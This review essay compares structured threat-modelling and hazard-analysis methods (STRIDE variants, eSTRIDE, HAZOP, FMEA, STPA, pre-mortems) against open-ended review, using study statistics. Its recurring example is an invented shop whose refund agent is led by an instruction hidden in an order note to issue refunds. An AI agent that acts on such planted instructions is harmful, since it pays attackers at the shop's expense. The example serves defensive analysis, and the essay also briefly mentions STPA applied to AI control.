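These recall figures measure coverage of STRIDE's own catalog, so they don't account for flaws outside every lens. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in one of the method's threat trees. A real threat missing from the trees counted as a mistake if a team reported it and was left out of the scoring if no team did.

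The study has no comparison group, open-ended or otherwise. The closest thing to one comes from the third year, when the four teams wrote security requirements for logins and access both before and after using STRIDE. At first they just assumed that some kind of login existed, but afterward they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. By then, however, they had also spent many more hours on the system, which might have helped even without STRIDE.

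### Looking at parts or at the links between them

The analysts in that study considered one element at a time, an approach called STRIDE per element. In STRIDE per interaction, analysts consider two connected components and what passes between them, such as a note sent from the order records to the agent. This should make it easier to notice threats that depend on both components.

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) compared the two STRIDE variants using 110 master's students, randomly divided into teams of about four that each used one variant. The teams had four hours to analyze a system that monitors homes through sensors and alerts the owners. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment in a two-hour class with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs.

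| Average per team | 110 students, per element | 110 students, per interaction | 45 students, per element | 45 students, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 40% | 43% |
| Recall | 62% | 49% | not measured | not measured |

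The hours in this table are for whole teams, so the first experiment's 4.35 threats per hour can't be compared with the earlier study's 1.8 per person-hour. For a team of four, 4.35 threats per hour is about 1.1 per person-hour.

The only significant difference in the main measures was in recall in the first experiment, where teams looking at single elements did better by 13 points (p = 0.028). This is weaker evidence than it looks because Tuma and Scandariato tested three main measures, and a standard correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.017.

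The students' materials may also explain the gap. The interaction chart is much larger than the element chart, and a smaller share of its entries concern tampering and denial of service. Tampering accounts for 15% of the entries in the element chart and 4% in the interaction chart. Teams using the element chart found significantly more correct threats in both categories. Recall results were similar with denial of service excluded, so that category alone doesn't explain the gap.

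In the replication, the teams looking at interactions were more productive, but one pair accounts for most of their lead. That pair found ten correct threats in about 55 minutes, along with 30 incorrect ones. Without it, the interaction teams average 2.8 correct threats per hour, close to the element teams' 2.5. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, allowing a gap of half a threat per hour in productivity and five percentage points in precision. They could not show equivalence on either measure, so the experiment does not establish which variant is better or whether the choice matters.

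Neither experiment had a group that worked without STRIDE. Neither separately scored threats that depend on two components, which would matter most to an organizer who hopes to catch boundary failures. Even STRIDE per interaction would show the refund attack only in pieces, because the instruction passes from the customer to the order records, then to the agent, and then to the payment service as a refund request.

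### Following important data through the whole system

The eSTRIDE method follows information from one end of a system to the other, but only where the analysts expect the most serious harm. They first list the system's assets and decide how important it is to keep each one secret, intact and available. Then they trace the assets for which at least one of these properties is a high priority, and skip the threat categories that don't affect the high-priority properties.

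*Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an update to a truck's control unit. A driver downloads new software with a phone app, which passes it to the truck through a Wi-Fi device. The analysts give the software's integrity a high priority, and its confidentiality and availability a low one. They look for ways to tamper with the software at each step from storage to control unit, but they can skip information disclosure and denial of service. With STRIDE, they would consider both for every process, store and flow. If the software contains a secret key, confidentiality should have had a high priority, and the analysts will overlook a serious leak.

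Tuma and her colleagues compared the methods at two automotive companies. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system. Most participants at the large truck maker had security training or considered themselves experts. Nearly all participants at the other, a smaller company that develops and tests autonomous driving, considered themselves security novices.

| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Driving company, STRIDE | Driving company, eSTRIDE |
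|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team members | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Time spent | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats, high priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct threats, medium or low | 8 | 5 | 34 | 17 |
| Incorrect threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |

In both companies, the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority threats and fewer lower-priority ones. The total number of correct threats found per hour hardly differed between the methods.

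At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, and worked longer, for a total of about 20.7 person-hours against 11.5 for the STRIDE team. It found 0.39 high-priority threats per person-hour and the STRIDE team found 0.35, so most of its advantage there could come from the additional effort. At the driving company, the eSTRIDE team was the same size as the STRIDE team and found two and a half times as many high-priority threats in less time. This satisfies the *PACE* rule for crediting a gain, at least for high-priority threats.

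Each company had only one team per method, though, so the result could reflect the people as much as the method. Tuma and colleagues had also developed eSTRIDE, and they decided which threats were correct and how serious they were, consulting the companies' experts in doubtful cases. The difference in false alarms at the truck maker means little, because 13 of the STRIDE team's 15 incorrect threats were described in too little detail to assess.

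The two teams' findings overlapped little. At the truck maker, they had 6 of 19 distinct correct threats in common, a Jaccard similarity of 32%. At the driving company, they had 14 of 58 in common, or 24%. Two independent teams that each find 36% of the threats, like the average student team, would have an expected overlap of about 22% even if they used the same method, so the low overlap doesn't show that the methods complement each other or that companies should use both. A second STRIDE team at each company would have shown how much of the difference came from eSTRIDE, but neither company had one, or an open-ended team.

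### Imaginary attackers and decks of cards

Another way to narrow a review is to give analysts a particular attacker to consider. In Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, analysts invent a person with a motive, goals and skills, and work out how that person would misuse the system. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) gives the example of Mike, a former contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment. After failing to get a job with the city, he steals a control computer, disables the alarms at pumping stations and makes the stations release sewage. Mead based him on a man who did something similar in Australia in 2000.

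Security Cards, from the University of Washington, are meant to encourage creativity instead of reliance on checklists. A team brainstorms by sorting through cards about human impact and about attackers' motivations, resources and methods. This gives people more freedom than STRIDE, but it isn't open-ended review, because they still work through four prescribed topics.

Mead and her colleagues compared STRIDE with Security Cards and Persona non Grata in an experiment with more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone system or an aircraft maintenance app, then learned a second method and applied it to the other system. The results cover 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using Persona non Grata.

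No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but their results varied substantially, as did those of the STRIDE teams. Teams using Persona non Grata were the most consistent but had the narrowest focus. The Software Engineering Institute, which evaluated these methods, also reports that Security Cards can reveal almost all types of threat but produce many false positives, while Persona non Grata produces few.

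So the attacker lens improved precision and consistency but reduced coverage. Because consistent teams mostly find the same threats, a second Persona non Grata team would probably add less than a second Security Cards team would, unless the organizer gave the teams different attackers. An organizer with only one team might reasonably choose Persona non Grata.

Teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but this result is hard to interpret. If the count includes every type that at least one team found, Security Cards had an advantage because 23 teams used it, compared with 13 and 17 for the other methods. The reference list also came from professionals, and Mead notes that threats outside it could be false positives or merely unusual. She expected that combining Security Cards with Persona non Grata would give more complete and consistent results. She and her colleagues built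 a hybrid method that also used parts of STRIDE, but the Software Engineering Institute judged the study of it inconclusive. The original comparison had no teams working without a method.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) did include reviewers without a lens. They asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code for user registration online. The code had two planted flaws: it wrote a user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

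The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group just reviewed the code. The second was also told that the researchers were interested in security issues. The third and fourth groups received the same security instructions and a checklist. The third group's checklist had 22 general items, and the fourth's had seven items chosen to suit this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

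| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Security and general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Security and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

In the study by Braz and colleagues, developers told only to look for security problems were about four and a half times as likely to find a flaw as those given no security instructions, a large effect for such a simple instruction. Across both flaws, they made 44 of 82 possible detections (54%), compared with 8 of 66 (12%) without the instructions. Braz and colleagues say the instructions made developers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

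One reviewer told to look for security problems was more likely to find each flaw than three uninstructed reviewers would be, assuming the three missed flaws independently. At least one of the three would find the logged password 9% of the time and the use of MD5 51% of the time. Matching the instructed reviewer would take about four uninstructed reviewers for MD5 and about 20 for the logged password. The estimate of 20 is very rough because only one uninstructed developer found that flaw.

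The reviewers set their own pace, so the groups may not have spent equal time. People who spent longer were more likely to find the logged password, but the effect of the instructions remained after the researchers adjusted for review time. A bigger concern is that 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment didn't finish it. Those who did may have been unusually motivated, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of different groups.

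The checklists added no significant improvement. Perspective-based reading may have helped individuals by giving them a procedure to follow, but here the instruction to focus on security raised detection without one. However, a gain of ten points could easily go undetected with groups of about 40, and some developers admitted ignoring the checklist or reading it only after the review. A checklist also cannot replace knowledge, as one participant who had it still thought MD5 was a good choice.

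Both planted flaws were security flaws, and the researchers had removed other problems they noticed in the code, so no scored flaw fell outside the security lens. Some uninstructed developers said they had concentrated on other things, such as the code's structure and readability. They might have found more defects of that kind than the security reviewers did, but the study had none to score. The results also don't include false alarms.

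An adversarial review would probably show a smaller effect. These uninstructed developers thought they were doing an ordinary code review, and three of them said finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility. Reviewers told to look for any way a system can fail would already be thinking about attackers. A fair test would plant several kinds of flaws, then give one group that general instruction and the other a security lens.

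### Language models that overlook secondary categories

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, tested whether five language models could apply STRIDE's categories. They gave the models six known threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which categories each threat belonged to, using prompts with and without examples, and with and without internet search. The experiment had no open-ended group for comparison, and because the models were given the threats, it tests how they sort findings rather than how many they would find.

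The instructions allowed a threat to belong to more than one category, but the models often named only the most obvious. In nearly every answer, they classified eavesdropping on the connection between two parts of a base station as information disclosure alone. The reference answer also includes spoofing and tampering, because an attacker who can listen to an unprotected connection may also be able to forge or alter messages on it. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy call these additional threats "second-order" threats.

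This would be a problem for an organizer who uses STRIDE's categories to divide work among reviewers. If a model classifies the eavesdropping threat as information disclosure, the reviewer responsible for tampering may never see it. The reviewer who does see it might recommend encrypting the connection, which hides the traffic but doesn't necessarily stop someone from changing it. Neither reviewer would then address the tampering, even though one of them had found part of the failure.

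Some of the models' apparent mistakes are debatable. In another threat, an attacker impersonates the network component that handles a phone's registration. All five models called this spoofing, which is STRIDE's category for impersonation, but the reference answer is information disclosure, because the attacker obtains the user's private data. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest that the models took the network's perspective rather than the user's, and acknowledge that their reference classification may not be the only valid one. With six threats, a few such judgments can change a model's score considerably.

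*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) used the same six threats to test eight fairly small open models in 52 configurations. The models with extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity texts did not consistently do better than the general models they came from. Larger models usually did better, but not by enough to be reliable. This experiment also had no open-ended group, and neither it nor the 2025 one tested the much stronger models available in late 2026.

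Pourhanifeh and colleagues let the models list several categories because forcing a single choice can suppress valid secondary ones. Their scoring could still suppress some, because when they ran a model ten times with some randomness, they normally counted a category only if it appeared in at least five runs. If a model's answers included the tampering risk in four runs, the combined answer would usually omit it. As in *PROBE*, this kind of agreement rule tends to favor precision over recall.

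## Hazard analysis in safety engineering: HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Safety engineers look for accidents where threat modelers look for attacks, and they have used fixed procedures to do it since at least the 1960s. A hazard, in their sense, is a state of a system that could lead to harm if other conditions are bad enough. Three of their methods divide a design in different ways:

- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes one part of a process at a time and uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to imagine departures from what the designers intended.
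- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go component by component and list how each one could fail.
- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts examine the commands that parts of a system give each other and the feedback they get in return.

Like STRIDE per element and STRIDE per interaction, these methods divide the analysis into parts but don't necessarily assign those parts to different reviewers. A HAZOP team usually has a leader and five or six people from different disciplines, who discuss the same part and guide word together. Someone may then connect two concerns that reviewers working separately would not have connected, but everyone has to sit through every item.

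### One braking system, three analyses

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. A controller uses radar, a camera and other sensors to estimate the risk of hitting something ahead, and warns the driver. If the driver doesn't react, it signals the brake controller, which calculates the necessary pressure and applies the brakes. If the driver does brake, the system resets and leaves the braking to the driver.

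That reset could cause a collision even if every component works. Suppose the driver hears the warning and presses the pedal lightly. The pedal sensor reports the press, the controller resets, the brakes apply the light pressure the driver asked for, and the car hits the one in front.

A HAZOP team might start with the pressure signal that goes to the brakes. "No" means the signal never arrives and the car doesn't slow down. "More" suggests braking so hard that the car behind can't stop, "less" braking too gently, and "reverse" might mean that the brakes release when they should apply. The team then looks for causes of each deviation. A cut wire or a driver touching the pedal could explain a missing signal, but the team will think of the driver only if somebody in the room knows about the reset.

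In an FMEA, the analyst fills in a table with rows for each component. One row might cover a loose connection that stops the pedal sensor from sending a signal, so that the car keeps braking after the driver has taken over. The light press doesn't belong in this row, because the sensor reported it correctly. The analyst could add a row for the reset function, with the failure "resets although the driver is braking too gently", but they would already have to know about the hazard to write that row.

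The analyst also rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings. Sulaman and colleagues give a failed switch from automatic to manual braking a score of 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. They give an attacker imitating a sensor 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, because they consider this very unlikely. They acknowledge that such scores can mislead. The scores would mislead more in an adversarial review, because an attacker causes failures on purpose, however rarely they happen by chance.

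Analysts using STPA begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car too close to an obstacle to stop. They draw a diagram of which part controls which, and consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give the command when the system needs it.
- It gives the command when doing so causes harm.
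- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

The reset is one of the commands, so the analyst has to consider when it would cause harm. One such case is when the driver is braking, but not hard enough. The analyst then works out that the controller would reset at that moment because it treats any press of the pedal as proof that the driver has taken over. The resulting requirement is that the controller must not reset unless the driver is braking at least as hard as the controller would have.

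The prompt doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. In the STPA that Sulaman and colleagues used for their comparison, the analyst considered an unsafe reset signal and rated it negligible, reasoning that the automatic braking would still prevent a collision. But according to the paper, the automatic braking switches off when the driver brakes. None of the 22 hazards in the analysis is a reset while the driver is braking too gently.

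### What FMEA and STPA each found alone

One member of Sulaman's team had applied STPA to the braking system in an earlier study. For the comparison, a second member did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. Neither had a time limit. The team didn't time the analyses precisely but estimated afterward that both had taken about equally long.

The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA identified 22, for 30 distinct hazards in total. According to the paper's text, the methods shared 13 hazards, STPA alone found nine and FMEA alone found eight. But in the paper's list of matches, two STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 STPA hazards. STPA therefore found 11 hazards alone, FMEA found eight alone, and the Jaccard similarity is 11/30, or 37%.

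Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards into types, and one hazard could have several. They published percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Type of hazard | Only STPA | Only FMEA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software error | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All distinct hazards | 11 | 8 | 11 |

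STPA found all five interaction hazards and FMEA found three. STPA's advocates would predict this, but a difference of two hazards is weak evidence. Sulaman and colleagues saw a clearer difference in the causes, which the STPA listed in more detail and which more often included lost or delayed communication. Neither analyst found a human-error hazard, such as the driver pressing the pedal lightly. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input.

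Only one analyst applied each method, so the differences in results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience and the STPA analyst had five years of research experience, which may have helped the FMEA do about as well as the STPA.

The comparison also lacks a second STPA analyst, so it doesn't measure how much repeating the same method adds. If the two analysts missed hazards independently and all hazards were equally hard to find, an overlap of 11 between lists of 22 and 19 (counting matched hazards once) implies about 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards in total. A second STPA analyst as good as the first, also with independent misses, would then have added roughly nine hazards to the STPA list, compared with the eight that the FMEA added. Two people using STPA would probably miss some of the same hazards, so the real gain could be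 below nine, but these numbers don't show that changing the method was better than repeating it.

### A controlled experiment and some friendlier comparisons

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA and FMEA with fault trees. To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from one accident and works backward to the events that could cause it, joining them with "and" where several must happen together and "or" where one is enough.

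The experimenters randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software. They worked individually and merged their lists at the end.

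| Average per technique | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Minutes used | 116 | 94 | 88 |

All three differences in the top row are statistically significant, though each average rests on only three group reports. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure recall, but they divided by the number of requirements the groups reported, not the number the systems needed. The shares add up to 100%, so either no two techniques led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total counts shared requirements more than once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many requirements each technique found alone. It also doesn't show how many were wrong or unnecessary, and a technique that led students to write more requirements would have scored better whether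 or not the extra ones were valid.

STPA groups reported 36% more requirements than FMEA groups but took 23% more time, so they reported only about 10% more per minute. All groups had the same two hours available, and the FMEA groups chose to stop early. An organizer who pays for a fixed session might call that matched effort. The rule in *PACE* is based on the time actually used, so under that rule the comparison is undetermined.

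Other comparisons have favored STPA more strongly. Sulaman and colleagues describe one on an unmanned cargo spacecraft, in which STPA identified every cause that fault trees and FMEA had, plus others. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had developed STPA took part in the earlier comparisons with bottom-up methods like FMEA. The literature on perspective-based reading has the same problem. An analysis done after an official one may also benefit from what the official one already lists.

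*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) compared these methods on automatic emergency braking, using a framework for assessing whether people will accept and use a technology. The results could help a company choose a method its engineers will be willing to use, but they don't measure how many hazards the engineers would find with it.

A 2007 experiment by Stålhane and Sindre, which Sulaman and colleagues summarize, compared FMEA with misuse cases, in which analysts start from descriptions of how people use a system and imagine what could go wrong. Misuse cases were better for failures in users' interactions with the system, and FMEA was better for failures in its inner workings, which is closer to what people hope for from separate lenses.

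### The reply from people who analyze components

Critics of FMEA and fault trees usually say that these methods miss accidents in which every part works. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) makes this argument for STPA, and adds that people often consider the causes STPA finds a superset of those the older methods find. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give an example of what can go wrong between parts. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were too close together. An analyst who examined each cooling system separately might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

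Sulaman and colleagues defend FMEA on several grounds. Analysts can enter interface errors, timing problems and mismatches between hardware and software as causes in the table, and the software version of the method prompts them to do so. They also trace effects upward, recording the effect of a small part's failure as a failure of the larger unit that contains it. Analysts can arrange the resulting lists, which critics call endless, in levels and use the risk scores to decide where to start. STPA has no equivalent step for ranking hazards. An FMEA considers one cause at a time, but practitioners can add a fault tree for failures that require several causes at once.

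The eight hazards that only the FMEA found are evidence that STPA, at least as ordinary analysts apply it, doesn't find everything FMEA does. The FMEA also found three interaction hazards, which shows that analysts who work component by component can still find interactions. But this defense of FMEA is strongest for hazards that start with a failure whose effects spread. When a driver presses the pedal lightly and every part responds correctly, there is no failure to trace upward. An FMEA analyst has to think of that hazard without the method's help, while STPA at least provides a place to record it.

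### What people fail to notice is missing

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, conclude that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness, and call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. A finished HAZOP still looks exhaustive because the team has applied every guide word to every part. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, argues from his own experience that the leader is mainly responsible for the quality of a study, but that problems in the organization can spoil it too.

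Neither of those conclusions gives a miss rate. To count the hazards a HAZOP team missed, someone needs another record of hazards, such as the plant's later history. Taylor did this in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, which studied a risk analysis during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. Few organizers of a design review can wait that long, so most have to use the review's own list of hazards to judge how much it leaves out.

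Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people make that judgment in a 1978 experiment, which Slovic and colleagues recount. They showed students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a pruned tree with three of the main branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

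If people had noticed that the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, they would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems", raising it from 7.8% to 46.8%. The experimenters also gave the full tree and the pruned one to professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
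|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, students moved 6.2 of the 39 points they should have (16%), while mechanics moved 15.5 of 38.1 (41%). *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more were less biased but still didn't fully adjust. So expertise helps, but even a mechanic who works on starter motors can underestimate what is missing from a diagram that omits them.

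In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree did.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the bias. People may find it hard to think of causes the tree doesn't show (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters (credibility). The results supported the first two. Ambiguity makes the bias a bit less alarming, because someone who counts a starter problem under "battery" has still thought of it. Similarly, a reviewer with a loosely worded lens might report a flaw that a strict reading would exclude.

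These experiments measured how much people thought a list left out, not how many faults they could find. They bear most directly on the organizer who chooses the lenses. In the invented online shop, three lens reviewers found more flaws than three open-ended reviewers with the same blind spots as long as s, the share of flaws outside every lens, was below about 37%. If s is really 46.8% but the organizer guesses 14%, as the students did, the organizer will expect the lens reviewers to find 62% of the flaws. They will find 49%, while the open-ended reviewers would have found 53%.

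Adding a lens called "anything else" may not solve this. The pruned fault trees had a branch like that, and people gave it far too little weight. An organizer with the same bias would assign the lens too few hours. Having someone look for failures before seeing the list of lenses might work better, though the fault-tree experiments didn't test that.

### The same methods applied to AI systems

Most of the work on AI from 2025 and 2026 demonstrates a method without comparing it with another. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, comes closest to addressing whether structure helps. He applied STPA to a published scenario about AI control, meaning safeguards intended to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. He concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and recommends using it to complement existing safeguards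 or check their coverage. Showing that unstructured analysis does miss these causes would require giving reviewers with no set method the same scenario and the same number of hours.

STPA suits the shop's refund agent fairly well. "Issue a refund" is a command, so the analysts have to consider when it would cause harm. They can then trace the information behind a harmful refund from the agent's memory back to the order note in which an attacker hid an instruction. That path crosses several components, and STPA gives the analysts a reason to follow all of it.

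STPA takes too long for rapid development, and developers often lack the expertise to use it, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which demonstrates the method on machine-learning products with help from language models.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that helps engineers analyze hazards, and sets more than 20 rules for the tool. One rule has the tool warn engineers that it may have missed hazards in certain areas and prompt them for more. This is sensible, but the pruned trees suggest that engineers will probably think hardest about the areas the tool names, and the worst omissions may be in other areas.

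*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA much as its defenders would want. Its failure modes include changes to tool interfaces, unclear rules for escalating problems to people, and, in multi-agent systems, communication failures and unexpected collective behavior. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) goes further by organizing its whole analysis around failures that emerge when agents interact. Both give reviewers an explicit place to record boundary failures, though they will help most with kinds of interaction that somebody has already thought of.

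HAZOP has an AI version too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises to check whether people who make decisions about an AI system understand its risks. In one, they spend 90 minutes applying the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" to a safety analysis, without automated help, to find objections that nobody has recorded. In another, they look for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. A short experiment could combine the exercises by having two groups search for the same planted errors for 90 minutes, one with the guide words and one without.

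## Pre-mortems: imagining that the plan has already failed

HAZOP's guide words and STPA's prompts tell analysts where to look for trouble. In a pre-mortem, the organizer leaves that open and changes the question. Instead of asking what might go wrong, the organizer announces that the plan has already failed and asks why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the steps for a project team:

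1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then says that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally find impolitic to mention.
3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has mentioned yet. They keep taking turns until the list is complete.
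4. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

At the invented online shop, the leader might say that a year has passed and the shop has had to shut down its refund agent. One person writes that an attacker hid instructions in an order note. Another writes that customers with poor English gave up on the agent, a failure that doesn't clearly belong to security, privacy or reliability.

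A pre-mortem is an open-ended alternative to assigning lenses, since everyone may name any failure. An organizer can also combine the two, for example by asking the privacy reviewer to imagine that the agent has leaked customers' addresses and explain how it happened.

One of Klein's examples is a project to give military air planners new algorithms. A man who had said nothing during the long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. So a pre-mortem may help people think of failures, or it may just get them to mention what they already know. Outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws should need less encouragement to speak up, so they may gain less from a pre-mortem.

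Klein's procedure also differs from an ordinary meeting in several ways. People imagine that the plan has already failed, they write alone before anyone speaks, and everybody gets a turn. Software inspectors usually read alone before they meet too, but they don't imagine a failure. If a pre-mortem does better than a group discussion, the imagined failure isn't necessarily the reason.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

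Advocates often say that a pre-mortem improves people's ability to identify risks by 30%. Klein bases this figure on a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already occurred, "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes ...".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 experiment measured only how many reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess the quality of those reasons, so their result doesn't justify Klein's use of "correctly".

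Others have repeated the stronger version anyway. For example, EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide from a group of US Department of Energy contractors, cites Klein's article for the claim that the technique improves the ability to identify risks by "up to 30%".

The difference between the two versions could decide whether a pre-mortem is worth holding. Suppose a pre-mortem leads each open-ended reviewer in the invented shop example, with its 100 real flaws, to report 30% more:

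| Invented reviewers | Real flaws, each | False alarms, each | Precision of one reviewer | Real flaws found by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | 65.7% |
| 30% more findings, same mix | 39 | 65 | 37.5% | 77.3% |
| 30% more findings, all extras false | 30 | 74 | 28.8% | 65.7% |

In the second row, the group finds 1 − 0.61³ = 77.3% of the flaws, more than the 67.6% the three lens reviewers found even among flaws that fell inside a lens. The group's gain is only about 18%, though, because colleagues had already found some of the flaws each person adds. In the third row, the pre-mortem only adds work. The 1989 result is compatible with both rows.

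### Lower confidence in the plan

People can also be less confident in a plan after a pre-mortem, whether or not they have found more of its real flaws. Researchers have mostly measured confidence, probably because that requires only a rating scale, while counting real flaws requires a list of known flaws to check against.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. The cons-only group is the useful comparison because those students also looked only for problems but didn't assume that the plan had failed. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

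In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a plan that required everyone at their university to change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among the students who imagined failure (p = 0.024). In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no significant difference to confidence. The researchers did not score the reasons for failure that the students wrote down in either experiment.

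A drop in confidence is good only if people were too confident, and these experiments didn't establish how likely either plan was to work. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) tested a related technique by comparing lawyers' predictions about their own cases with the eventual results. The lawyers were overconfident, and those who first listed reasons they might not reach their goals gave estimates that matched the results no more closely than the others' did. The lawyers didn't imagine that they had already lost, so a pre-mortem might have worked better.

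A longer list of reasons for failure doesn't always lower confidence. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure in an exam. The effect depended on both what the thoughts were and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to think of twelve reasons for failure might take the struggle as a sign that failure is unlikely. An organizer who demands a long list from every reviewer could therefore get more findings but a team that takes them less seriously.

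### Blaming bad luck

The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), found a side effect. In three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people in total predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no imagination exercise.

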